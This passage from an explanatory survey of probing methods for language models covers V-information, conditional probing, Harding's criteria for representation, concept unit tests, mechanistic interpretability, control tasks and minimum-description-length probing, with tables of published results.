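By the data-processing inequality, the gain can't be negative. For a perfect probe, it equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds once the word is known. For example, "rust" can be a noun or a verb, but after "the old keys" it is a verb. This information is a fact about English, and any model that gives different sentences different representations would give the same gain. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations.

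They estimated the gain for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 neural-network probes for each estimate and keeping the best. The fixed vectors came from fastText, a standard set of word vectors. The table gives some of the results in bits. A dependency label is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, in relation to the word it depends on.

| Property and language | Entropy H(*T*) | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Estimated gain |
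|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Part of speech, Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Part of speech, Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Dependency label, English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dependency label, Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.05 |

For parts of speech, BERT beat the fixed vectors in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency labels, it beat them in all eleven, but by at most about 12 percent of the entropy. A word alone is usually enough to identify its part of speech, so a high score on the part-of-speech task is weak evidence that a model represents sentence structure.

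The negative figure for Turkish is impossible in theory. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had limited training data and were further from perfect on BERT's vectors than on the fixed ones. They admit that some representations may make syntax easier to extract than others, and recommend that future work find a rigorous way to measure this. Their results therefore depend on ease of extraction, which mutual information does not measure.

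### Information that a limited probe can extract

The main reply to this argument is that its mathematics is correct but probing should not measure mutual information, because mutual information does not reflect how much computation it takes to extract the information. For example, GPT-2's hidden states contain the input text, but the recovery algorithm has to run GPT-2 repeatedly to recover it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the problem has a single correct answer and that the difficulty lies in computing it efficiently.

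Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the difficulty into account. They begin with a set V of allowed predictors, for instance all linear probes. Each predictor *f* takes a hidden state, or no input at all (written ∅), and assigns a probability to every label. The remaining uncertainty is that of the best predictor in the set:

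H_V(*T* | *R*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[*R*](*T*)],

H_V(*T*) = inf E[−log₂ *f*[∅](*T*)].

Here E is the average over the data and inf is the lowest value that predictors in V can reach or approach. The V-information is the reduction in uncertainty,

I_V(*R* → *T*) = H_V(*T*) − H_V(*T* | *R*).

Xu and colleagues also require that V include the option of ignoring the input, so that seeing *R* never makes the best prediction worse. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

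A second toy network shows the difference. It has two neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The subject is plural when the two values agree and singular when they differ. The two neurons together determine number completely, but no weighted sum of them separates plural from singular, since plural covers both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the next layer multiplies the two values, the product is +1 for every plural subject and −1 for every singular one.

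| Representation | Mutual information with number | V-information for linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Their product in the next layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The next layer has created usable information, although the data-processing inequality means it cannot have created mutual information. Xu and colleagues illustrate the same effect with encryption. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out a message from its encrypted version, so both versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But for a reader with realistic computing power, decrypting the message makes its topic much easier to predict.

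In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) direct this reply at Pimentel and colleagues. A table that assigns an arbitrary whole number to every sentence would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT's hidden states, but BERT has done useful processing that the table hasn't. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing.

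Two of the original critics moved in a similar direction. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, concede that the earlier argument described only the limit of unlimited data, where there would be no point in using a pretrained model at all. Their new measure depends on how many examples the probe has seen. With very few examples, BERT's large vectors made probes overfit and left them worse off than a simple guess from label frequencies. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches V-information under fairly general conditions, so the two proposals differ mainly in how they treat the cost of learning. (A related method, minimum description length, also charges for the complexity of the probe.)

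### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract the score of a simple baseline, such as a fixed vector for each word, from the score of the hidden state. This can mislead them when the two encode different information. For example, a hidden state might mark the part of speech only for ambiguous words like "rust" and contain nothing about words like "the". Most words are unambiguous, so the fixed vectors would predict more labels correctly and the hidden state would get a negative score, even though it contains exactly the information the fixed vectors lack.

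Hewitt and colleagues instead give the baseline *B* to both probes. One sees *B* together with the hidden state, the other sees *B* together with a row of zeros. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates

I_V(*R* → *T* | *B*) = H_V(*T* | *B*) − H_V(*T* | *B*, *R*).

A linear probe can always give the hidden state zero weight, so this quantity is never negative, apart from errors in fitting. With unlimited probes it would equal the gain of Pimentel and colleagues, because the hidden state determines the word, but with limited probes the two can differ.

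Simple subtraction and conditional probing give different results in ELMo, the recurrent model that Hewitt and Manning had also studied. ELMo has a layer of fixed word vectors followed by two layers that use context. With simple subtraction, linear probes found 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent decline came from losing information that was already in the fixed vectors. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers, but the portion supplied by context lasted into much deeper layers. Part-of-speech information may therefore seem concentrated in the early layers partly because word identity becomes harder to extract in later ones. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning on the fixed vectors did not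 change the pattern across layers.

### What "encodes" means once the probe is part of the definition

A drawback of V-information is that a claim that a model encodes number is incomplete unless it specifies V, the family of probes allowed. In the network with two neurons, number is fully encoded for a probe that can multiply and absent for a linear one, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either description.

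The choice of probe can affect conclusions about real models. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, grouped the hidden states of training words so that each group contained only one part of speech and didn't overlap with groups for other parts of speech. For BERT and ELMo, 17 groups were enough for the 17 parts of speech, so linear boundaries could separate them perfectly. RoBERTa-large needed 1,487 groups. Its parts of speech are not linearly separable, and Zhou and Srikumar infer that a linear probe isn't the best one for this model. But a linear classifier still got 99.97 percent of the training words right, so the practical difference is smaller than the number of groups suggests.

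V-information depends on the choice of V, but this isn't necessarily a defect. Once V is fixed, the amount of V-information is a fact about the hidden states and the data, and a researcher can be wrong about it. Similarly, cryptographers call a code secure only with respect to an attacker with limited computing power, and this doesn't make security a matter of opinion. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that information in general depends on the observer's computational resources. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm are short.

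Researchers still have to justify their choice of V. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, argue that the choice should follow from the study's goal, which researchers should state openly. Hewitt and colleagues treat each choice as a hypothesis about how the model arranges the information, rather than naming one family as correct. On this view, the structural probe tests whether squared distances reproduce a parse tree. That is a good reason to be interested in simple probes, but it doesn't connect them to what the model itself can extract.

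In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose that a probe should have the same architecture as the component of the model that receives the hidden states. The output layer of a language model computes weighted sums and turns them into probabilities, so a linear probe is the right choice for the last hidden state. In earlier layers, only the attention heads can combine information from several words, so a probe for parse trees should be an attention head.

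Their attentional probe applies two trainable matrices *K* and *Q* to the hidden states and computes a score for each pair of words,

α_ij = (*K* **r**_i) · (*Q* **r**_j).

As in a normal attention head, an exponential function turns the scores into weights. The probability of a tree is the product of the weights on its links, divided by the sum of these products over all possible trees. Training adjusts *K* and *Q* to make the human parse as probable as possible.

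An average English sentence contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its dependency tree. The attentional probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits from BERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but far fewer from an untrained network with BERT's architecture. Requiring *K* and *Q* to be equal, which makes the probe more like Hewitt and Manning's, lowered the best English result to 23 bits. The structural probe had therefore underestimated the syntax available to the model, if availability is measured by what an attention head could extract. The gap between the trained and untrained networks also answers the original objection, since mutual information would be the same before and after training.

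This is the most principled choice of V so far, because it depends on the model's design and not on the researcher's taste. But the researcher still has to decide which component to imitate. A probe that copied all the remaining layers and could retrain their weights might be powerful enough to extract nearly everything, and V-information would approach mutual information again. Copying only the next component avoids this but ignores what later components could do together.

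Even a probe with the right architecture gives only an upper limit, because it learns new weights while the model's own weights are fixed. When Pimentel and colleagues used the attention weights that BERT's trained heads compute, no head produced anything close to a parse tree. The heads may divide the syntactic information among themselves, but the 28 bits measure only what one head could extract if it had been trained to parse.

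## Views that ask for more than readable structure

A probe built like an attention head measures what such a head could extract from BERT's hidden states, but BERT's own heads may extract something else. Many philosophers and researchers therefore want more than decodability before they say that a model represents grammar or that anyone has interpreted it. Some want evidence that the model uses the information. Some want an account of how the model turns sentences into predictions, and others think the standard depends on what people need the finding for.

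Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate the worry with a pond. If someone throws block letters that spell a word into the water, the word might be recoverable from the ripples with a good enough instrument. The ripples carry the information, but the pond doesn't use it, and nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

### Harding's three criteria

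Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions on representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and turns each into an experiment on a language model. She divides the model at the hidden state under study into an upstream part, which turns a sentence into that state, and a downstream part, which turns the state into an output. The model performs a task, such as predicting the next word, that has a measure of how good each output is. Her criteria apply collectively to the hidden states for all the task's inputs.

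| Criterion | Requirement | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about the property | Train a probe and test it on new sentences |
| Use | The system uses this information for the task | Remove the information and check whether the output gets worse in the expected way |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property | Correct the hidden state on an input where the model fails and check whether the output improves |

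Because philosophers disagree about the details, Harding calls the criteria building blocks for a theory of representation, but suggests that researchers can in practice treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient.

Ordinary probing tests the first criterion. Harding adopts Pimentel and colleagues' argument that a probe's cross-entropy sets a lower bound on mutual information. She also accepts that hidden states preserve nearly everything in the input, so this criterion alone excludes very little.

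The experiment for use has to meet two conditions. Let *h* be a hidden state, *a*(*h*) the same state after the ablation, and *g* a probe for number. The ablation has to make the probe less certain:

H(*g*(*a*(*h*))) > H(*g*(*h*)).

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities the probe assigns. A probe that gives "plural" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, and one that gives it 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit. The inequality must hold for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the downstream part of the model. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the hidden state, so an ablation that makes one probe fail may leave the information intact where those layers read it. Harding suggests considering only linear probes, or only the smallest successful probes, but treats both limits as provisional.

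The other condition is that the ablation leaves the rest of the hidden state alone. For any other property, such as tense, a probe *g*′ should give almost the same probabilities before and after:

D(*g*′(*h*) ‖ *g*′(*a*(*h*))) ≈ 0,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. Harding's example is a version of BERT that has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Suppose a researcher removes the information about number and BERT now rates the two forms equally. This looks like evidence that BERT was using number. But if the ablation also scrambled the information about sentence structure, BERT may only have lost track of which noun is the subject.

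In the toy network with two neurons, removing the direction (1, 1) satisfies both conditions for linear probes. In two cases, setting neuron 1 to zero erases tense as well, so it fails the second condition. In the other two, it changes nothing, so it fails the first.

Harding also requires that the output get worse in an expected way. In an example she credits to a referee, a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent after "the man with the children". If the model relies on number, ablating number should bring both close to 50 percent. A shift to 99 percent "was" and 1 percent "were" might also count as worse performance, but the model would still be distinguishing singular from plural. Ablating number also shouldn't change the relative probabilities of verbs such as "rusted" and "vanished", which have the same form in the singular and plural. If it does, the ablation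 has probably removed something else as well.

The experiment for misrepresentation starts with a model error, such as continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are". Either the hidden state wrongly encodes the subject as plural, or it encodes the subject correctly and later layers cause the error. The researcher alters the hidden state so that every plausible probe gives "singular" a higher probability than before, while the outputs of probes for other properties stay the same. If the model then becomes more likely to produce "is", the original state misrepresented the subject's number. If the probes already classified the original state as singular, the error probably arose elsewhere. A hidden state that carries no information about number can't misrepresent it in this sense.

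No one can train every plausible probe or control for every other property, and Harding presents these as ideal experiments that real ones approximate to different degrees. Some properties may be impossible to separate. In present-tense sentences, the subject's number almost always matches the form of the verb the model is about to predict, so a hidden state that seems to represent a plural subject could equally represent an upcoming plural verb. Harding accepts that in some such cases there may be no fact about which property the model represents.

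### Whether a representation must be able to misrepresent

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. "Robust" here means that the behaviour withstands small changes in circumstances. The conditions overlap heavily with Harding's first two criteria, but Yetman leaves out the third.

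Harding includes misrepresentation because she wants representations to explain a system's failures as well as its successes. Yetman replies that they explain neither on their own, because a system can fail reliably with accurate representations and succeed with inaccurate ones. A person with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost every time if they always hold the compass backwards. A person whose map is right only about the highways can still reach every destination by staying on them. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state, even though nobody can know something false.

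Harding's text contains most of a reply. Her criterion requires only that error be possible, and she says that treating an input as if it had a property it lacks typically makes performance worse, "though not always". The driver on the highways is one of the exceptions she allows. She also defines an incorrect representation by its effects when the rest of the system interacts with it in the usual way, and someone holding a compass backwards is not using it in the usual way. A trained network also has no separate user who could turn the map around, because training shapes the later layers together with the states they read. Harding applies her account only to representations in a system's components, not to what a whole person knows or believes.

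Yetman's example also seems to rely on the notion of misrepresentation, which it is meant to show we can do without. To say that a map is wrong about the side streets is to say that it misrepresents them. Elsewhere in the paper, Yetman gives an inaccurate map as one possible reason a driver fails to arrive. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a list of tests should include the possibility of being wrong than about whether representations can be wrong.

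Harding's third criterion, that a representation must be able to misrepresent, may add little as a separate test. Suppose a researcher changes the hidden state for "The keys to the cabinet" from plural to singular, leaves everything else alone, and the model switches to "is". The altered state now misrepresents a plural subject, so the same experiment shows both that the model uses the state and that the state can misrepresent. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes similar criteria for beliefs, calls the third criterion redundant for its purposes. The experiment is still useful because it can locate the source of a particular mistake.

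Whether a state can misrepresent also depends on what "information" means. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If representing were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding and Yetman both use mutual information, a statistical relation across many inputs, so a single hidden state can still be wrong.

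Yetman has another objection, which matters more for experiments. Harding's criteria apply relative to one task, but a map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other. If a model represents number in this more general sense, removing the part of the hidden state that it uses for verb agreement should also affect other choices, such as the one between "it" and "them" after "The keys fell, so I picked". Success on verb agreement alone would establish only Harding's narrower claim, which is easier to test. A researcher could support Yetman's claim by running Harding's experiment on several tasks.

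### Tests drawn from Fodor's theory of concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested both what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses, and got opposite results in the same systems. They took their standards from Jerry Fodor's 1998 theory of concepts. According to this theory, concepts are causes and effects in the mind, and complex concepts are built from simpler ones that keep their identity in every combination. "John" has to be the same concept in "John loves Mary" and "Joe loves John", or people couldn't combine it freely with others.

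Lovering and Pavlick defined 18 classes of images of simple shapes, with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). These eight features were the atomic concepts. A dax, for instance, consisted of ovals with clean outlines in a horizontal layout.

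The researchers tested five encoders, the networks that turn an image into a vector. One had been trained to classify photographs, two came from CLIP, a system trained on images and their captions, and two had been trained only on the new shapes. Linear probes detected the atomic concepts in each encoder's output, and a separate linear classifier predicted the class. To remove a concept, the researchers used iterative nullspace projection, which finds a direction that separates the concept's values and deletes that direction. The process can be repeated, but they reported results after one round.

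The encoders did well on two preliminary tests. Classification accuracy was about 98 percent when colour was not misleading. Probes for the atomic concepts also worked on classes absent from their training data, though accuracy fell to around 75 percent when that data contained only one class for each value of a concept.

In the modularity test, deleting the layout from the representation of a dax should make the layout unreadable but leave "oval" and "clean" readable. Lovering and Pavlick counted accuracy above 75 percent on the remaining concepts as a pass. All five encoders largely passed. Most failures came in the harder setting with one training class per value, where removing one concept sometimes damaged another.

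The causal test measured whether the same deletion changed the predicted class. With layout deleted, the classifier should confuse classes that differ only in layout and still distinguish those that differ in shape. All five systems failed because the classifier's accuracy on the deleted concept stayed far above chance. More rounds of deletion lowered accuracy on every concept, including those the researchers were trying to preserve.

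One explanation is that the encoder represents "dax" as a whole alongside its parts, and the classifier relies on the whole. Lovering and Pavlick looked at earlier layers to investigate this. The atomic concepts became readable before the classes did, as expected if the network builds classes from concepts. On individual images, however, the concept probes and the classifiers mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, since two classifiers that are both guessing can disagree even if they rely on the same information.

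They also couldn't rule out a fault in the removal method, which deletes only linear information and which they applied to the encoder's final output. Harding's conditions suggest two possible faults. After one round of removal, the concept probe could no longer read the layout, but the class-naming classifier, which was also linear, still could, so some layout information had survived. Further rounds damaged the other concepts, which violates the condition that an ablation leave other properties alone. Because neither version removed the layout information cleanly, the failed causal test is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the concepts. The experiments do show that a system can pass a modularity test with one set of probes while its predictions still draw on information those probes no longer detect.

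The results apply to image models and artificial shapes. For the three pretrained encoders, the researchers had also added the classifier whose answers counted as the system's predictions. Finding out whether language models use the grammar that probes find in them would require removal experiments on those models.

### Interpretability as an account of the mechanism

Even a perfect ablation at "cabinet" couldn't show how the hidden state there came to encode the grammatical number of "keys". Millière and Buckner describe a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a system's parts, their causal interactions and how they are organised to produce a phenomenon. By this standard, a probe identifies at most a candidate part.

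Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes several senses in which a model can be transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its entire calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A small formula with meaningless variables would be simulatable but not decomposable, and a huge model with millions of clearly labelled parts would be decomposable but not simulatable.

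The toy network is both simulatable and decomposable, as long as one describes it in terms of directions. The language model Pythia-410M isn't simulatable, because a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than ten years to compute a single prediction. A number probe can't change that, but it may contribute to decomposability by giving one direction a meaning, although the rest of the model would remain unlabelled.

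Explaining a language model's behaviour requires identifying the parts that matter and what they do. Being able to carry out the model's calculations wouldn't be enough. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers could write down a complete mathematical description of a model as one enormous function, and that this would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a particular context.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition of understanding. By this definition, people understand how a network reaches its decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling it or improving its design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's aims similarly, as evaluating,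 predicting and controlling behaviour by studying internal representations and computations.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two approaches to interpreting a network. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and then test them. Concept-based research starts with a human concept, such as grammatical number, and looks for a part of the network that corresponds to it. Probing is concept-based, so it depends on researchers choosing the right concepts. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock, by a method based on Fourier transforms. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it, and a probe for carried digits would probably have missed it.

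Concept-based work also requires careful labelling. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, that responds strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would also respond to these mentions, so Anthropic's researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge produced the strongest responses. They then amplified the feature, and the model began to bring up the bridge in answer to unrelated questions.

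A probe for grammatical number raises the same problem. A direction that responds to "The keys" might mark any plural noun or only a plural subject. "The key to the cabinets" helps separate the two because it contains a plural noun, but its subject, "key", is singular. Intervening on the direction can then show whether it affects the verb. But knowing what each part responds to and influences doesn't tell us how the parts work together.

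In Solinsky and Pakhomov's account of Pythia-70M, attention copies a plural mark from the subject noun to the last word before the verb. This comes closer to a mechanism, but by the standard of Sharkey and colleagues, the account should also predict what happens in new constructions. For example, "The key and the lid" takes "are", though neither noun is plural. If the model only copied a plural mark from a noun, it should produce "is". If it reliably produces "are", something else must supply the plural, and the account needs another step. A probe that correctly decodes "plural" from the hidden state at "lid" wouldn't reveal what that step is.

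Researchers have more formal ways of comparing a proposed mechanism with a network, such as causal abstraction, but a complete account of a large model remains a distant goal. Sharkey and colleagues say the field still has far to go on most of its aims. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which seeks complete mechanistic understanding, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by how well they work on safety-related tasks. Someone who takes the pragmatic approach can reasonably ask whether a given task requires knowing the mechanism at all.

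### Interpretability for a purpose

In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system, and so can't settle by measurement alone whether it is good enough. A system may need no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long practical experience has shown that it can be trusted. They also proposed evaluating explanations by how well they serve a task, ideally with the people who will rely on them.

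For probes, this means the evidence required depends on the job. A probe used as a detector only has to report correctly whether a property is present in new data. Its user doesn't need to know how the model computes the property, or whether the model uses it. Probes may be well suited to this job. Yetman cites evidence that they detect representations in language models more reliably than dictionary learning, a newer method that breaks hidden states into many features without using labels.

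The number probe for Pythia-410M was modestly more accurate than a classifier that saw only the last word before the verb. The gain is still useful for a detector, because it cuts mistakes from about 15 to 7 per hundred sentences.

Whether 7 mistakes are few enough depends on the use. Suppose an editor looks for agreement errors by flagging every sentence whose verb doesn't match the grammatical number the probe predicts. If 100 of 10,000 sentences contain such an error, and the probe is right 93 percent of the time on both correct and incorrect sentences, it will flag 93 of the 100 errors but also 693 of the 9,900 correct sentences. Only about 12 percent of the flagged sentences will contain an error. Learning more about how the model uses grammatical number would improve that figure only if it led to a more accurate probe.

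The probe's test data are also a problem because every sentence contains an attractor, so a classifier can often succeed by guessing that the subject and the last noun differ in number. In ordinary text the last noun is often the subject, as in "The keys are", and this rule gives the wrong answer. The probe may have learned some of this shortcut from the hidden states. High accuracy on held-out sentences from the same collection can't rule that out, so the editor would have to test the probe on the kind of text it will be used on.

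A developer who wants to repair the model's own agreement errors needs evidence of use, because changing the hidden state along the probe's direction helps only if the later layers respond to that direction. The developer also needs evidence of separateness, since the repair may otherwise change the verb's tense along with its number. A linguist who wants to know whether the model has learned a general rule of agreement needs to understand at least part of the mechanism.

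Grammatical number is easy to detect because people can label as many sentences as they like and count the detector's mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues also hope to monitor AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour, where reliable labels are much harder to obtain. They warn that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables, and need carefully chosen data and well-defined concepts. If developers can't test a detector on the cases that matter most, knowing what it responds to is one of the few reasons they could have to trust it. On the purpose-based view, then, a detector needs an explanation unless there is enough good test data to replace one.

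## Whether the syntax lies in the model or in the probe

A probe can be accurate for two reasons that have little to do with the grammar a model represents. It may have learned the task by itself from thousands of labelled examples. It may also rely on something that usually accompanies syntax, such as a word's identity or the distance between two words. Researchers have devised controls for both problems, but a control that rules out memorising often doesn't rule out reliance on these correlates.

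### Random tags

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech. "Cabinet" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, so a probe that can recognise the word from its hidden state could look up the tag as if in a dictionary. To measure how well a probe can do this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a task that they could solve only by memorising. For each word in the vocabulary they drew one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. "Cabinet" might count as a preposition throughout, and "the" as an adverb. No amount of grammar helps with such labels. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and define

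selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

For dependency links, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on. The control task randomly assigns each word one of three rules: the word attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

The table shows their results, in percent, for the first contextual layer of ELMo. A bilinear probe is the version of a linear probe used for pairs of words. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) here is a small neural network with one layer of neurons between input and output.

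| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP with 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP with 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | MLP with 1,000 neurons | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, even the linear probe got 71 percent of the random tags right. The large MLP beat it by 21.6 points on those tags but by only 0.1 points on the real ones, so it used its extra capacity almost entirely to memorise. Cutting the MLP down to ten neurons barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, didn't reliably help.

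A high control score shows that a probe could have memorised the real labels, not that it did. On dependency links, the MLP was 3.3 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure that a bilinear function can't extract. They also found a case in which the MLP seemed to work out a label itself instead of extracting it from ELMo. In company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although the treebank counts it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They guess that the MLP detected a plural ending and a proper name separately, then combined them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

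### Untrained networks

Training a probe on an untrained network also shows what the probe can do alone. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman reported that probes predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained recurrent networks as from trained ones. Random weights scramble the input but rarely turn two different words into the same vector, so a probe can still identify the word and learn its usual tag. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probe fewer examples, and so less opportunity to memorise, the gap between trained and untrained networks widened.

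Hewitt and Liang built a baseline of this kind by running ELMo's word vectors, which ignore context, through a recurrent network with random weights.

| Hidden states | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | MLP: accuracy | MLP: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

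The linear probe is about as accurate on ELMo's second layer as on the random baseline, but its selectivity is much higher. It learned the random tags with 75.7 percent accuracy from the untrained network and only 65.2 percent from the second layer, so words are harder to identify in the second layer. Because the probe still gets about as many real tags right, Hewitt and Liang infer that it is using something ELMo learned, not just word identity. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a probe that scores 65.2 percent can still look up most of the words in a text, and a rough guess at a word's identity may be enough to predict its real tag.

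The same numbers complicate comparisons between layers. Probes identify parts of speech more accurately from the first layer, as several studies had found. That layer is closer to the word vectors, so its advantage may come from words being easier to recognise there.

An untrained network's score also depends on which weights the researcher leaves untrained. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset every weight in the small version of GPT-2, and an MLP probe then got 47.9 percent of parts of speech right, compared with 94.0 percent for the trained model. The figures for a linear probe were 38.8 and 89.6 percent. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference in their results to the word vectors alone, but the claim that untrained networks do almost as well as trained ones doesn't hold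 for every kind of reset.

### An objection to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang describe a control task as one that only the probe itself can learn. If that were strictly true, the probe's score on the task wouldn't depend on the model. Li and colleagues tested this on GPT-2. Resetting the model's weights lowered the MLP's accuracy on random tags from 69.6 to 45.7 percent and the linear probe's from 48.8 to 35.8 percent. The control score therefore also measures how easily a probe can identify words from the hidden states.

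Hewitt and Liang relied on this dependence themselves when they compared ELMo's layers, so the objection doesn't apply to that use of selectivity. It matters more when researchers use selectivity to rank probes. Li and colleagues developed a method without a separate classifier. They put the word in question after the sentence and trained a sequence of vectors, placed before the text, to make GPT-2 produce the right label. GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. The table compares the three methods on parts of speech, in percent.

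| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, reset GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 |

Prompting is the worst of the three by selectivity but the best by the reset model, since always guessing the most common tag would already give 12.6 percent. Li and colleagues trust the reset model and conclude that prompting learns little by itself. Another possible reading, part of which they raise, is that the trained vectors act on the computation inside GPT-2, so they can achieve a lot in a working model and very little in a scrambled one. In that case, we can't tell from the low score on the reset model whether the vectors taught the working model something new.

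### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both a probe's final accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states encode the property clearly, a probe will soon predict the labels well, and Alice will have little left to send.

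In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe, at log₂ *K* bits for each label if there are *K* possible labels. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ₊₁ | *H*ᵢ₊₁).

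Here *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *Y*ᵢ₊₁ and *H*ᵢ₊₁ are the labels and hidden states of block *i* + 1, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. The sum runs over every block after the first.

Suppose Alice has to send the grammatical number of 16 subjects. Each subject has one of two labels, so sending them without a probe would take 16 bits. Model A marks number in a simple way and model B in a complicated one. The table gives the probability that each probe assigns to the correct label, which is the same throughout a block, and the resulting number of bits.

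| Subjects | Model A: probability | Model A: bits | Model B: probability | Model B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 2.00 | no probe yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| 9–16 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Total | | 3.37 | | 6.88 |

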